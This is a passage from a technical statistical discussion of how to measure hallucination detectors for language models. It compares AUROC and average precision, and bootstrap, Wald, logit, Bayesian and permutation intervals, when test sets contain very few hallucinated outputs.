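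The swap formulas above show why rarity alone can't justify the rule. The two metrics weight ranking mistakes differently, and which weighting is better depends on how people use the scores. A newspaper with time to check only the 20 most suspicious sentences should care about the top of the list, but a hospital that needs to catch nearly every false statement should care about the hallucinations that rank low, and ranking mistakes there barely change AP.

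Using AP can also lead developers to prioritise some kinds of hallucination over others. If a model hallucinates mostly about legal cases, those answers will tend to fill the top of the ranking, and better ordering there raises AP more than the same improvement among rarer medical errors further down. AUROC rises by the same amount for each positive-negative pair whose order is corrected, wherever the pair is in the ranking.

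*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* raises a further objection from medicine, where missing a disease and wrongly diagnosing one both do harm. The area under the precision–recall curve concentrates on the positives, so covering both classes requires a second area, computed with the labels reversed.

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Su and colleagues reanalyzed a breast-cancer screening trial with more than 42,000 women and 335 confirmed cancers. Digital mammography had the higher AUROC, 0.753 against 0.735 for film, but film had the higher AP, 0.166 against 0.144. They note that the AP result fits a later US government panel's finding that evidence for replacing film was lacking, but this is weak support for AP. Su and colleagues estimate the standard error of the AP difference at between 0.009 and 0.020, depending on a correlation they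 couldn't measure, so even 335 positives may be too few to distinguish the two methods.

If people will act only on a detector's top few flags, AP is closer than AUROC to measuring what they need. But a test set with five hallucinations has too few positives to measure performance at the top. AUROC is steadier with so few positives, although it measures ranking across the whole test set.

### Intervals for average precision

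Boyd and colleagues used simulations to test 95% intervals for AP. They drew scores from three pairs of distributions (normal, beta and uniform), kept the prevalence at 10%, and varied the test set from 200 items (20 positives) to 10,000. They measured the coverage of each interval over 10,000 simulations.

| Interval | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Middle 95% of 1,000 stratified redraws | Generally below 95%, approaching it as the test set grows |
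| Cross-validation | Mean and variance of the scores from ten folds | Generally below 95%, in a few cases below 75% |
| Binomial | AP ± 1.96 × √(AP(1 − AP)/m) | Consistently at least 95% |
| Logit | The binomial idea on a log-odds scale | Consistently at least 95% |

The bootstrap intervals were often slightly too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Boyd and colleagues liken resampling with replacement to shrinking the data by a factor of 1.5, and estimates of average precision are more biased in smaller samples.

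Cross-validation makes this bias worse. If 200 items with 20 positives are split into ten equal folds, each fold has two positives among 20 items. A random ranking has an expected AP of 0.12 on the whole set but 0.22 on each fold. Averaging the ten folds doesn't remove the error because their estimates all tend to be off in the same direction. In some of the simulations, coverage was still too low with 10,000 items.

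For the logit interval, one computes L = log(AP/(1 − AP)) and its standard error 1/√(m × AP × (1 − AP)), takes 1.96 standard errors either side, and converts the limits back with 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Unlike the binomial interval, it can't go below 0 or above 1. For an observed AP of 0.30, the two methods give these results:

| Positives | Binomial interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.74 |
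| 10 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.40 |

Neither formula uses the number of negatives. They probably work because precision lies between 0 and 1, so its variance across the positives can't exceed AP(1 − AP). This bound is usually larger than the real variance, which leaves some room for the uncertainty the formulas ignore.

The rows for five and ten positives go beyond what Boyd and colleagues tested, as does any prevalence far below 10%. In the mammography trial, where under 1% of women had cancer, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.020 for the AP of film. Su and colleagues got 0.022 from both the bootstrap and a large-sample formula they derived, so the binomial formula isn't always conservative. The binomial and logit intervals also both fail if all five positives rank at the top, because AP is then 1,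 which gives the binomial interval zero width and leaves the logit undefined.

Even so, the logit interval helps check published results. For Gupta and Buscaldi's 0.362 with 265 starting points, it runs from 0.31 to 0.42, which includes the scores of the two other detectors they tested on the same tokens, 0.330 and 0.371. For the 0.242 on the Mistral-7B test set, with 57 starting points, it runs from 0.15 to 0.37. That score comes from a smaller model that reads Mistral's output, and Mistral's own best score of 0.221 is well inside the interval. A paired comparison on the same tokens could detect smaller differences than these separate intervals suggest, but clustering among the tokens makes differences harder to detect.

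Some bootstrap variants do better than the version Boyd and colleagues tested. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the percentile bootstrap with the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which shifts the interval's limits to allow for bias and skew. With the scores for all classes pooled, BCa had significantly higher coverage for AP at all nine sample sizes tested.

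Anglin found a similar improvement for F1, a metric that combines precision and recall at one threshold. At a prevalence of 10%, coverage was higher when the bootstrap included a pseudo-count, a small artificial count that keeps an outcome's estimated probability above zero when the sample contains no examples of it. Anglin's simulations don't cover AP, but a bootstrap for AP has the same shortage of examples.

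### Resampling can change the prevalence

Boyd and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for AP because prevalence varies between resamples in an ordinary bootstrap. If 5 of 200 outputs are hallucinations, the prevalence is 2.5%, but about 12% of ordinary resamples contain two or fewer hallucinations (a prevalence of at most 1%) and about 13% contain eight or more (at least 4%).

This variation in prevalence alone can change AP substantially. At a threshold that catches 60% of hallucinations and flags 5% of correct answers, precision is 0.11 when the prevalence is 1% and 0.33 when it is 4%. An ordinary bootstrap would include this variation in the interval, even if the detector ranked the outputs equally well in every redraw. AUROC also becomes noisier when a redraw has fewer positives, but its expected value doesn't depend on prevalence.

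The appropriate bootstrap depends on how the researchers built the test set. If they chose the number of hallucinations, as in a balanced benchmark, the ordinary bootstrap adds variation in that number that the study did not have. If they labelled a random sample of a model's outputs, the prevalence is an estimate, and an interval for AP in deployment should reflect its uncertainty. Su and colleagues include this uncertainty in their large-sample formula, which may be one reason it gives a larger standard error for film mammography than the binomial formula does. A stratified interval describes the detector's AP at the test set's prevalence, so readers need to know that prevalence to interpret the interval.

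## How often bootstrap intervals miss the true AUROC

A 95% interval should miss the true AUROC in about 5 in 100 test sets. In the most relevant simulation, bootstrap intervals missed it in 18 of 100 test sets, each with five positives. The bootstrap resamples only the positives in the test set, and five positives usually vary less than the population they came from.

### Building the intervals

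The stratified percentile bootstrap for a test set with m positives and n negatives has five steps:

1. Draw m items with replacement from the positives.
2. Draw n items with replacement from the negatives.
3. Compute the AUROC of the redrawn set.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

The list of 20 outputs with hallucinations at ranks 1, 4 and 12 is small enough to bootstrap by hand. If the 17 negatives stay fixed to keep the sums short, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to draw three positives. Order doesn't matter, so these give ten different results.

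| Ranks of the positives drawn | AUROC | Ways out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 12 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 12 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 12 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1, 12, 12 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 4, 12, 12 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0.47 | 1 |

The highest and lowest results each have a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the percentile interval covers the whole range from 0.47 to 1.00.

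The basic bootstrap uses the same redraws but flips them around the observed value. Its reasoning is that if a redraw can fall 0.31 below the observed AUROC, then the observed AUROC could itself be 0.31 below the true one, so the 0.31 belongs on the upper side. In a formula,

basic interval = [2A − U, 2A − L],

where A is the observed AUROC and L and U are the percentile limits. For the list of 20 this gives 0.57 to 1.10, and the upper limit has to be cut back to 1. The two methods therefore disagree about whether an AUROC of 0.50 is plausible for this detector, although they use identical redraws.

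An unstratified bootstrap replaces the first two steps with a single draw of m + n items from the whole test set, so the number of positives varies between redraws. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) recommends keeping group sizes fixed when comparing two groups, even if the original sampling could have produced different sizes. AUROC compares positives with negatives, so this advice supports using the stratified bootstrap.

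### What the redraws can't contain

With five positives, there are "9 choose 5", or 126, different redraws of that class. When Tasche redrew five different scores 1,000 times, an average of 117 redraws were distinct, but only 52 were if two of the five scores were tied. With ten different scores, 983 of the 1,000 redraws were distinct.

This coarseness matters less than it might seem. The negatives also vary between redraws, which fills in some of the gaps between possible AUROC values. Ten positives allow 92,378 different redraws of the positives, which is plenty, yet the intervals in Tasche's simulation still covered the true value too rarely.

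A more serious limitation is that the bootstrap can't sample a kind of hallucination that is missing from the test set. If 20% of a model's hallucinations are confident inventions that the detector always misses, a test set with five positives has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of containing none of them, in which case neither the AUROC nor its interval reflects these misses.

An extreme case is an all-or-nothing detector, which ranks four out of five hallucinations above every correct answer and the rest below them all. Its observed AUROC is the share of positives in the sample that it ranks above the correct answers, so binomial probabilities give the exact coverage of the percentile interval. The interval contains the true AUROC of 0.8 in 67% of samples with five positives, 89% with ten and 92% with 20.

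With five positives, most misses happen because all five are the easy kind. Every positive then outscores every negative, so every redraw has an AUROC of 1 and the interval is [1, 1]. The basic bootstrap gives the same interval, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Five successes out of five are too little evidence to justify an interval of zero width. A detector that ranked 55% of all hallucinations above every correct answer and 45% below would have a true AUROC of only 0.55, yet its AUROC on a sample of five positives would be 1 about 5% of the time.

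The BCa bootstrap doesn't solve this. It estimates its correction for skew by leaving out one item at a time and seeing how the metric changes. When the detector separates the classes perfectly, the metric never changes, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* warns about this type of failure for any statistic that stays the same when one data point is removed. BCa is the default in SciPy's bootstrap function, so researchers may be using it without having chosen it.

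Unstratified redraws can also contain no positives at all, as about 4% do for the list of 20. With m positives among N items, the probability is (1 − m/N) to the power of N. For 200 items this gives:

| Positives in 200 items | Redraws with no positive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.004% |

In simulations of other classifier metrics, Anglin leaves out redraws that contain no positive cases. With five positives, leaving them out hardly affects the percentiles, but with two it removes about one redraw in eight. A paper that reports an unstratified interval should say how it handled these redraws.

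### Why the intervals are too narrow

Even when the test set contains every important kind of hallucination, a stratified bootstrap understates how much the positives vary. It treats the m observed placement values as if they were the whole population. The variance of that small population is the sum of squared distances from its own mean, divided by m. But the sample mean always lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, which is why the usual estimate of variance divides by m − 1 instead. The positives' part of the bootstrap variance is therefore too small by a factor of

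(m − 1) / m.

With five positives the factor is 4/5, which makes the standard error about 11% too small. It is 18% too small with three positives and 29% too small with two.

The factor depends on the size of each separately drawn group, not on the total number of items. Hesterberg encountered this while teaching at the UK Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating. The survey had only two people in each stratum, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), however many strata there were.

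The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the standard error. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is right only when the standard error is known, and an estimate from five values is often far too low. The t distribution corrects for this by raising the multiplier to 2.78 for five values. A percentile interval instead extends about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side. These are smaller than the usual standard errors, so the distance equals only about 1.75 usual ones, and the interval is 63% as wide as the t interval.

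With these two errors, an interval of ±1.75 standard errors from five values covers the true mean 85% of the time if negatives are unlimited, the positives' placement values are normally distributed, and the bootstrap distribution is close to normal. Real placement values lie between 0 and 1 and tend to be skewed, which usually makes coverage worse.

More redraws reduce only the noise from random resampling and don't widen the interval. With five positives there are 3,125 equally likely ordered draws of that class, and a million redraws would just measure their frequencies more exactly. Using samples of nine values, Hesterberg shows that repeating the bootstrap on one sample gives nearly the same distribution each time, whereas different samples give distributions with very different widths. He considers 1,000 redraws adequate for a rough interval but recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy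 matters, because the tails are noisy.

The unstratified bootstrap happens to avoid part of the narrowness. The number of positives m varies around five in redraws of 200 items, so the average of 1/m is 0.256 instead of 0.2, which increases the positives' part of the variance by 28%. Multiplying by 4/5 brings it back to within 3% of the usual estimate. Two papers can therefore report "bootstrap intervals" for the same five positives whose widths differ by more than a tenth, depending on whether they stratify. The extra width isn't a good reason to prefer unstratified redraws, because the interval still lacks the t distribution's larger multiplier and can't include kinds of hallucination missing from the sample.

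### Tasche's simulation

Tasche tested the intervals on simulated credit scores, where defaulting borrowers correspond to hallucinations and lower scores indicate a higher risk of default. Defaulters' scores came from a normal distribution with mean 6.8 and standard deviation 1.96, and other borrowers' scores from one with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 2. This makes the true AUROC 0.716, a realistic value for a mediocre hallucination detector.

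Tasche ran 100 trials for each number of defaulters, which ranged from 5 to 50. Each trial also drew 250 other borrowers. He then resampled each group separately 999 times, computed the basic bootstrap interval and checked whether it contained 0.716. He also computed a normal-theory interval, which extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the observed AUROC.

The table shows how many of the 100 intervals contained the true value. The last two columns, which are not from Tasche, extend the calculation above to larger numbers of positives. That calculation accounts only for the two sources of narrowness.

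| Positives | Bootstrap, observed | Normal theory, observed | Bootstrap, calculated | Normal theory, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 85 | 88 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |

Chance could explain the differences between the observed and calculated values, so the two errors could account for most of the missing coverage. The limited number of distinct redraws may contribute little. Tasche attributes the poor result for five defaulters partly to the lack of distinct redraws, but finds the result for 15 surprising because that explanation no longer applies.

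The interval widths also support this. In the first five trials Tasche prints for test sets with five defaulters, the bootstrap intervals are on average 89% as wide as the normal-theory ones, which is close to √(4/5) ≈ 0.894.

Tasche also recorded how often the intervals included 0.5, meaning that the scores might be no better than chance. With five defaulters, 38 bootstrap intervals and 47 normal-theory intervals did. For comparison, he ran the exact Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether two groups differ in their ranks, and it did not detect a difference in 57 trials. So the bootstrap would have supported a claim of better-than-chance performance in 62 trials, and the exact test in only 43. The claim is true here, since the real AUROC is 0.716, but the bootstrap's extra successes come from intervals that are too narrow. Such intervals would also make a worthless detector appear better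 than chance more often.

Tied scores seem to reduce coverage further. In a second experiment, Tasche replaced the continuous scores with 17 rating grades, which left the true AUROC almost unchanged at 0.714. With five defaulters, coverage fell to 74 trials for the bootstrap interval and 81 for the normal-theory interval. Semantic entropy computed from five answers would produce even more ties.

In one of these trials, all five defaulters happened to have poor ratings, which produced an observed AUROC of 0.952 and a bootstrap interval from 0.914 to 1.00. The estimate was too high by 0.24, and the interval missed the true AUROC despite being one of the narrowest. It was narrow because positives that all rank near the top have similar placement values, so resampling them changes the AUROC very little. Test sets that give the highest AUROC estimates therefore tend to give the narrowest intervals.

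The coverage figures are uncertain because each comes from only 100 trials. With five positives, the interval contained the true AUROC in 82 trials, which is compatible with a true coverage between about 73% and 88%, so coverage falls short of the nominal level. With 20 positives, the interval contained it in 95 trials, which is compatible with 89% to 98%, and the corresponding count in the experiment with rating grades was 90. These results therefore don't establish that 20 positives are enough for adequate coverage.

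The simulation also used only one level of AUROC and one type of bootstrap interval, the basic one. An earlier study by Engelmann and colleagues drew small samples from a very large set of real credit scores and found that both normal-theory and bootstrap intervals worked with ten defaulters. Tasche agrees about the normal-theory interval at that size but not about the bootstrap.

### Simulations from 2026

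*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, published in January 2026, is much larger than Tasche's study. Its classification experiments use 19 trained models on 12 medical imaging tasks, giving 228 combinations. For each one, André, Heitz and their co-authors fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets for most sample sizes and compared percentile, basic and BCa bootstrap intervals, computed from 9,999 redraws of each test set. The metrics were accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, average precision, AUROC and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels.

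The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable across metrics. The basic bootstrap was usually the worst because its intervals tended to be off-centre. For AUROC and F1 in small samples, BCa had better coverage than the percentile method. This suggests that Tasche's results would have been somewhat better with the percentile bootstrap or BCa instead of the basic bootstrap, although neither solves the shortage of positives.

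The basic method probably performs poorly because AUROC varies more between test sets when its true value is lower. After a high result, the interval should therefore extend further below the estimate than above it, in case the detector is weaker than the result suggests. When the estimate is high, the AUROCs from bootstrap resamples usually have a longer tail on the low side, and the percentile method keeps it there. The basic method moves that tail to the high side, where much of it may lie above 1.

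For AUROC, median coverage reached 92.5% with only about 25 test images. That number counts all images, not just those in the rarer class, so it doesn't show that small test sets are safe when positives are scarce. With balanced classes, 25 images would include 12 or 13 positives, compared with five in a set of 200 outputs with 2.5% hallucinations. Some combinations also had unusually low coverage, which the median doesn't show. With test sets of 50 images, all of these combinations for accuracy and 18 of 23 for balanced accuracy involved imbalanced datasets.

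The study concludes that no interval method can fix class imbalance. It doesn't report AUROC coverage by number of positives or test the formula-based AUROC intervals. It therefore helps in choosing between bootstrap methods but doesn't show whether the bootstrap or the normal-theory interval is better with five or ten hallucinations.

Anglin's June 2026 study comes closer to the conditions of a hallucination test because it deals with text classifiers and rare categories. However, it covers F1 and simple proportions, such as recall and precision, but not AUROC.

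For F1, Anglin set the prevalence at 10%, varied the true precision and recall from 0.50 to 0.95, and drew 1,000 samples at each sample size. With 30 to 100 texts, or three to ten positives on average, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. With 100 to 300 texts, coverage was often still below 95%.

Anglin's pseudo-count adds one artificial case of each outcome (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative) before resampling. This brought coverage for F1 to around 95% in almost every setting. A similar fix for AUROC would need an invented score for each artificial item, and the result could depend heavily on where those scores rank.

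Anglin's results for proportions do apply to the all-or-nothing detector, whose AUROC is a proportion. They also show that normal-theory intervals aren't always safer. For proportions near 1 and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval of ±1.96 standard errors often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less. Non-bootstrap intervals for AUROC can also have low coverage. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, three common ones covered a true value of 0.9 only 88% to 90% of the time at a sample size of 40. Switching from the bootstrap to a standard formula is therefore not enough, though some replacements do better with few positives.

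### The case for the bootstrap

The bootstrap needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. This is an advantage over the Hanley–McNeil formula, but not over DeLong's method, which makes no such assumption either.

The bootstrap's flexibility is a better argument for using it. Hesterberg points out that researchers can bootstrap the statistic they care about without deriving a new formula. The same procedure works for AUROC, average precision or the difference between two detectors, and it takes seconds on a typical test set.

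Related items are the clearest example. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated an antibody test on 100 pigs with six blood samples each. They compared three methods. The ordinary bootstrap redraws individual samples, the cluster bootstrap redraws whole pigs with all their samples, and the hierarchical bootstrap redraws pigs and then samples within each pig. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each setting.

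The table shows the results for the experiment in which a pig's true status never changed and the true AUROC was 0.91.

| Share of variance between pigs | Ordinary bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| 45% | 75.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 98% | 55.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

In the last row, the ordinary bootstrap intervals missed the true AUROC almost half the time, even though there were 360 positive samples. These samples came from only 60 pigs, and the six from each pig were nearly identical. The cluster intervals were 2.4 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which matches the square root of the design effect (5.9 for six samples per pig and an intra-class correlation of 0.98).

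The equivalent for hallucination tests is to resample whole answers with all their claims, or whole questions with all their answers. This also works for answers that contain both true and false claims, because the related positives and negatives stay together.

However, the cluster bootstrap needs enough clusters. Anglin simulated estimating a proportion from 20 people with about 30 texts each. Even with artificial cases added, the cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical version. If 30 hallucinated claims come from five answers, the cluster bootstrap has only five units to resample, so it has the same problems as with five positives.

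The bootstrap also works well for comparing detectors. The researcher draws one set of items, computes both detectors' AUROCs on it and records the difference, so the interval keeps the benefit of testing both detectors on the same outputs.

With few positives, the bootstrap interval for the difference between two detectors' AUROCs can exclude zero too often. Suppose two detectors are equally good, negatives are plentiful, and each hallucination is equally likely to rank higher under either detector. With five hallucinations, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five rank higher under the same detector. Every bootstrap resample then gives that detector the higher AUROC, so the interval excludes zero. This alone produces a false-alarm rate of 6.25%, above the intended 5%. The rate rises further because the interval also excludes zero for some test sets in which four hallucinations rank much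 higher under one detector and the fifth ranks slightly higher under the other.

The bootstrap does better as positives become less scarce. In Tasche's experiment with continuous scores, the intervals covered the true AUROC in 93 to 97 of 100 trials for every number of positives from 25 to 50, and the differences between the bootstrap and normal theory almost disappeared. For very small samples, Hesterberg suggests it may be better to assume something about the shape of the distribution than to bootstrap. Smoothing alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Tasche estimated smooth score distributions before computing each AUROC, the bootstrap intervals with five positives covered the true value in 81 trials, compared with 82 without smoothing.

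## Other intervals and tests for few positives

The usual alternative to the bootstrap is an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed AUROC, with the standard error calculated from a formula. These intervals also miss the true AUROC too often when positives are few or the AUROC is high. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale fixes much of the problem, unless the detector separates the classes perfectly.

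### Intervals from a standard error

Statisticians call A ± 1.96 × SE a Wald interval. The common versions differ only in the standard error, which can come from DeLong's method, the Hanley–McNeil formula or Newcombe's modification of that formula. Newcombe replaced the class sizes in the numerator with their average N = (m + n)/2:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (N − 1)(Q1 + Q2 − 2A²)] / ((m − 1)(n − 1)).

Cho and colleagues tested all three on simulated test sets of 50, 100 and 200 items, with 50% or 70% positives and roughly normal scores. They used the same (m − 1)(n − 1) denominator for the Hanley–McNeil formula. Average coverage across the settings fell as the true AUROC rose.

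| True AUROC | DeLong | Hanley–McNeil | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.90 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

Most DeLong intervals that miss the true AUROC are too high. At a true AUROC of 0.95, about 10.8% of the intervals lay entirely above the true value and only 0.4% entirely below it. (The paper's printed definition swaps the two sides, but its results for estimates known to be too high show which is which.) As with the bootstrap, test sets that by chance make the detector look better than it is tend to give intervals that are both too high and too narrow.

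Newcombe's method looks best here, but the rarer class in these simulations averaged at least 15 items. With five positives and 195 negatives, nearly all the variance comes from the positives, and Newcombe's method obscures this by averaging the class sizes. At an AUROC of 0.8, its standard error is 0.113, compared with 0.135 from the Hanley–McNeil formula with the same denominator. Tasche simulated five positives, and his normal-theory intervals covered the true AUROC in 88 of 100 trials.

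### The logit transformation

A Wald interval is symmetric and can exceed 1. The logit interval avoids both problems for AUROC, as it does for AP. It uses L = log(A / (1 − A)), whose standard error is the standard error of A divided by A(1 − A). The limits convert back in the same way as for AP.

In *ssROC*, Gao, Bonzel and colleagues (2023) compared plain and logit intervals for the AUROC of algorithms that identify patients with a disease from their health records. In each setting, they simulated 5,000 datasets in which 30% of patients had the disease. With 75 labelled patients and a true AUROC of 0.921, the plain interval had 89.8% coverage and the logit interval had 94.9%. For an algorithm with an AUROC of 0.76, coverage was 93.0% and 95.4%, so the logit transformation helped more at the higher AUROC.

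These results come from datasets with about 22 positives each, not five. Their standard errors also come from perturbation resampling, which is similar to the bootstrap but smoother because it gives every item a random positive weight instead of leaving some items out.

Gao and colleagues' main proposal is to use unlabelled records as well. They estimate from the labelled cases how likely the disease is at each score, then use these probabilities to fill in the missing labels of 10,000 other records. The method is appealing for hallucination tests because unlabelled model outputs are easy to collect, but with 75 labels and an AUROC of 0.921, it reduced the actual standard error of the AUROC only from 0.033 to 0.031. Coverage of the logit interval also fell to 93.3%.

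Other simulations also support the logit interval. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, an interval labelled LT, apparently for logit transformation, had coverage of up to 96% in small samples and about 95% with 100 or 200 items. Several methods adapted from intervals for proportions had coverage between 92% and 98%. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) used a logit interval with DeLong's standard error and found coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 items in total.

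That study also includes a sample size formula based on the interval's lower limit instead of its width. If the true AUROC is 0.9, the formula gives 206 positives and 206 negatives for an 80% chance that the lower limit exceeds 0.85. This may be more useful than a target width for researchers who want to claim that a detector meets a minimum standard.

### An AUROC of 0.932 from five positives

One published hallucination test reports an AUROC of 0.932 with five positives and 195 negatives. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives Q1 = 0.873, Q2 = 0.899 and A² = 0.869, so

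SE² = [0.063 + 4 × 0.0040 + 194 × 0.0306] / 975 = 0.0062,

and the standard error is 0.079. The plain interval runs from 0.78 to 1.09, which is impossible at the top. For the logit interval, L is 2.62 and its standard error is 0.0785/0.0634 = 1.24. The limits are 0.19 and 5.05 on the log-odds scale, or 0.55 and 0.99 as AUROCs.

The choice of formula makes a large difference. DeLong's method needs the ranks of the five hallucinations, so the table shows the two extreme rankings that would give the same AUROC.

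| Method | Standard error | Plain interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley–McNeil, original | 0.079 | 0.78 to 1.09 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Hanley–McNeil, dividing by (m − 1)(n − 1) | 0.088 | 0.76 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.00 |
| Newcombe | 0.067 | 0.80 to 1.06 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| DeLong, four at the top and one below 66 negatives | 0.068 | 0.80 to 1.07 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| DeLong, all five below about 13 negatives | 0.018 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.96 |

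The last row is the least believable. DeLong's standard error is small there only because the five placement values happen to be nearly identical, and five similar values are weak evidence of how much the next hundred would vary. But if a formula ignores the ranks, its standard error depends on the distribution it assumes instead. The table below repeats the original Hanley–McNeil calculation with other distributions.

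| Assumed scores | Standard error | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, positives half as spread out | 0.032 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.054 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Exponential | 0.079 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Normal, positives twice as spread out | 0.079 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| All or nothing | 0.113 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

The all-or-nothing row is a theoretical limit, because five such positives could produce only AUROCs of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Even without that row, the lower limit varies from 0.54 to 0.83 depending on an assumption that can hardly be tested with five hallucinations.

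### When the observed AUROC is 1

If every positive scores higher than every negative, all these standard errors are zero and the logit is undefined. Cho and colleagues mention an exact method that Obuchowski and Lieber published in 2002 for estimates close to 1. There is also a simple bound that holds for any score distribution.

If a detector perfectly separates m positives from at least as many negatives, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the true AUROC, A, is 0.05^(1/m). To derive this, each positive is paired with a different negative. The pairs are independent, and each is in the right order with probability A. Perfect separation requires all m pairs to be in the right order, so its probability is at most A^m. The limit is the value of A at which A^m equals 5%, because a perfect result would be surprising if A were any lower. For a two-sided 95% interval, 0.025 replaces 0.05.

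| Positives, all above every negative | One-sided lower limit | Two-sided lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Without further assumptions, the two-sided interval for a perfect score on five hallucinations can still include chance level. With 195 negatives, assuming that the scores in both classes are normal with equal spread raises the one-sided lower limit from 0.55 to about 0.97. A paper that reports a narrow exact interval near 1 should therefore state the assumed model.

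### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval combines the test data with a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before the test. One method assumes that the scores in each class are normally distributed and puts priors on the two means and two standard deviations. After updating these priors with the data, it draws many sets of the four parameters and computes an AUROC from each set. The interval is the middle 95% of these AUROCs.

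Unlike the bootstrap, a Bayesian approach allows for score patterns absent from the sample. But with five positives, the prior strongly influences how widely hallucination scores can spread. The all-or-nothing detector shows this clearly because its AUROC is a simple proportion. After five successes out of five, a uniform prior gives an interval with a lower limit of 0.54. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives a lower limit of 0.62.

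For this detector, with a true AUROC of 0.8 and five positives, intervals from the uniform prior cover the true value in 94% of samples, compared with 67% for the percentile bootstrap. Bayesian intervals can therefore work well with very few positives, although this calculation uses the correct model for the scores, which is rarely known in real tests.

The Bayesian bootstrap assigns random weights to the observed items and recomputes the AUROC, so it still gives an interval from 1 to 1 when separation is perfect. When separation is imperfect, with five positives and many negatives, its standard error is 18% below the usual estimate, compared with 11% below for the stratified bootstrap.

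### Testing whether a detector beats chance

The exact Mann–Whitney test computes the probability of an AUROC at least as high as the observed one if the scores are unrelated to the labels. Under that assumption, every choice of m items as the positives is equally likely.

In the list of 20 outputs with hallucinations at ranks 1, 4 and 12, the AUROC is 40/51, or 0.78. Three hallucinations can be placed among 20 ranks in 1,140 ways, and 83 of these give an AUROC at least that high, so the one-sided p-value is 83/1,140 = 0.073. Scores unrelated to hallucination would do this well about once in 14 tests.

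Listing every possible assignment of labels takes too long for large test sets, so a permutation test samples them. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels K times and recomputes the AUROC each time. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an AUROC at least as high as the observed one) / (K + 1). The same procedure works for average precision and for tied scores.

If no scores are tied, the standard deviation of the shuffled AUROCs is √((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)). A normal approximation gives the AUROC a detector needs to beat chance at the one-sided 5% level.

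| Positives among 200 items | Standard deviation under shuffling | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.58 |

A detector whose true AUROC barely meets the required level will fail the test about half the time. This is consistent with Tasche's simulation, in which the exact tests missed a true AUROC of 0.716 in 57 of 100 trials with five positives.

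The result of 0.932 passes easily, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.00006. The p-value can be this small even though the logit interval reaches down to 0.55 or even 0.47, because the test's null hypothesis is that hallucinations and correct answers have the same score distribution, which is stricter than an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that ranks half of all hallucinations above every correct answer and half below has a true AUROC of 0.5. Yet with five positives, its measured AUROC is 0.8 or more in 6 of 32 samples, so the test rejects in 19% of cases instead of 5%. A small p-value therefore shows that the scores are related to the labels, but not that the detector ranks hallucinations higher on average.

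### What shuffled labels show in PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* runs a permutation check on its results with AUROCs above 0.85. It shuffles the test labels 30 times, scores the unchanged probe against each shuffle and reports only the mean AUROC. The eight means lie between 0.495 and 0.502. The paper treats a mean near 0.50 as confirmation that class imbalance did not produce the signal.

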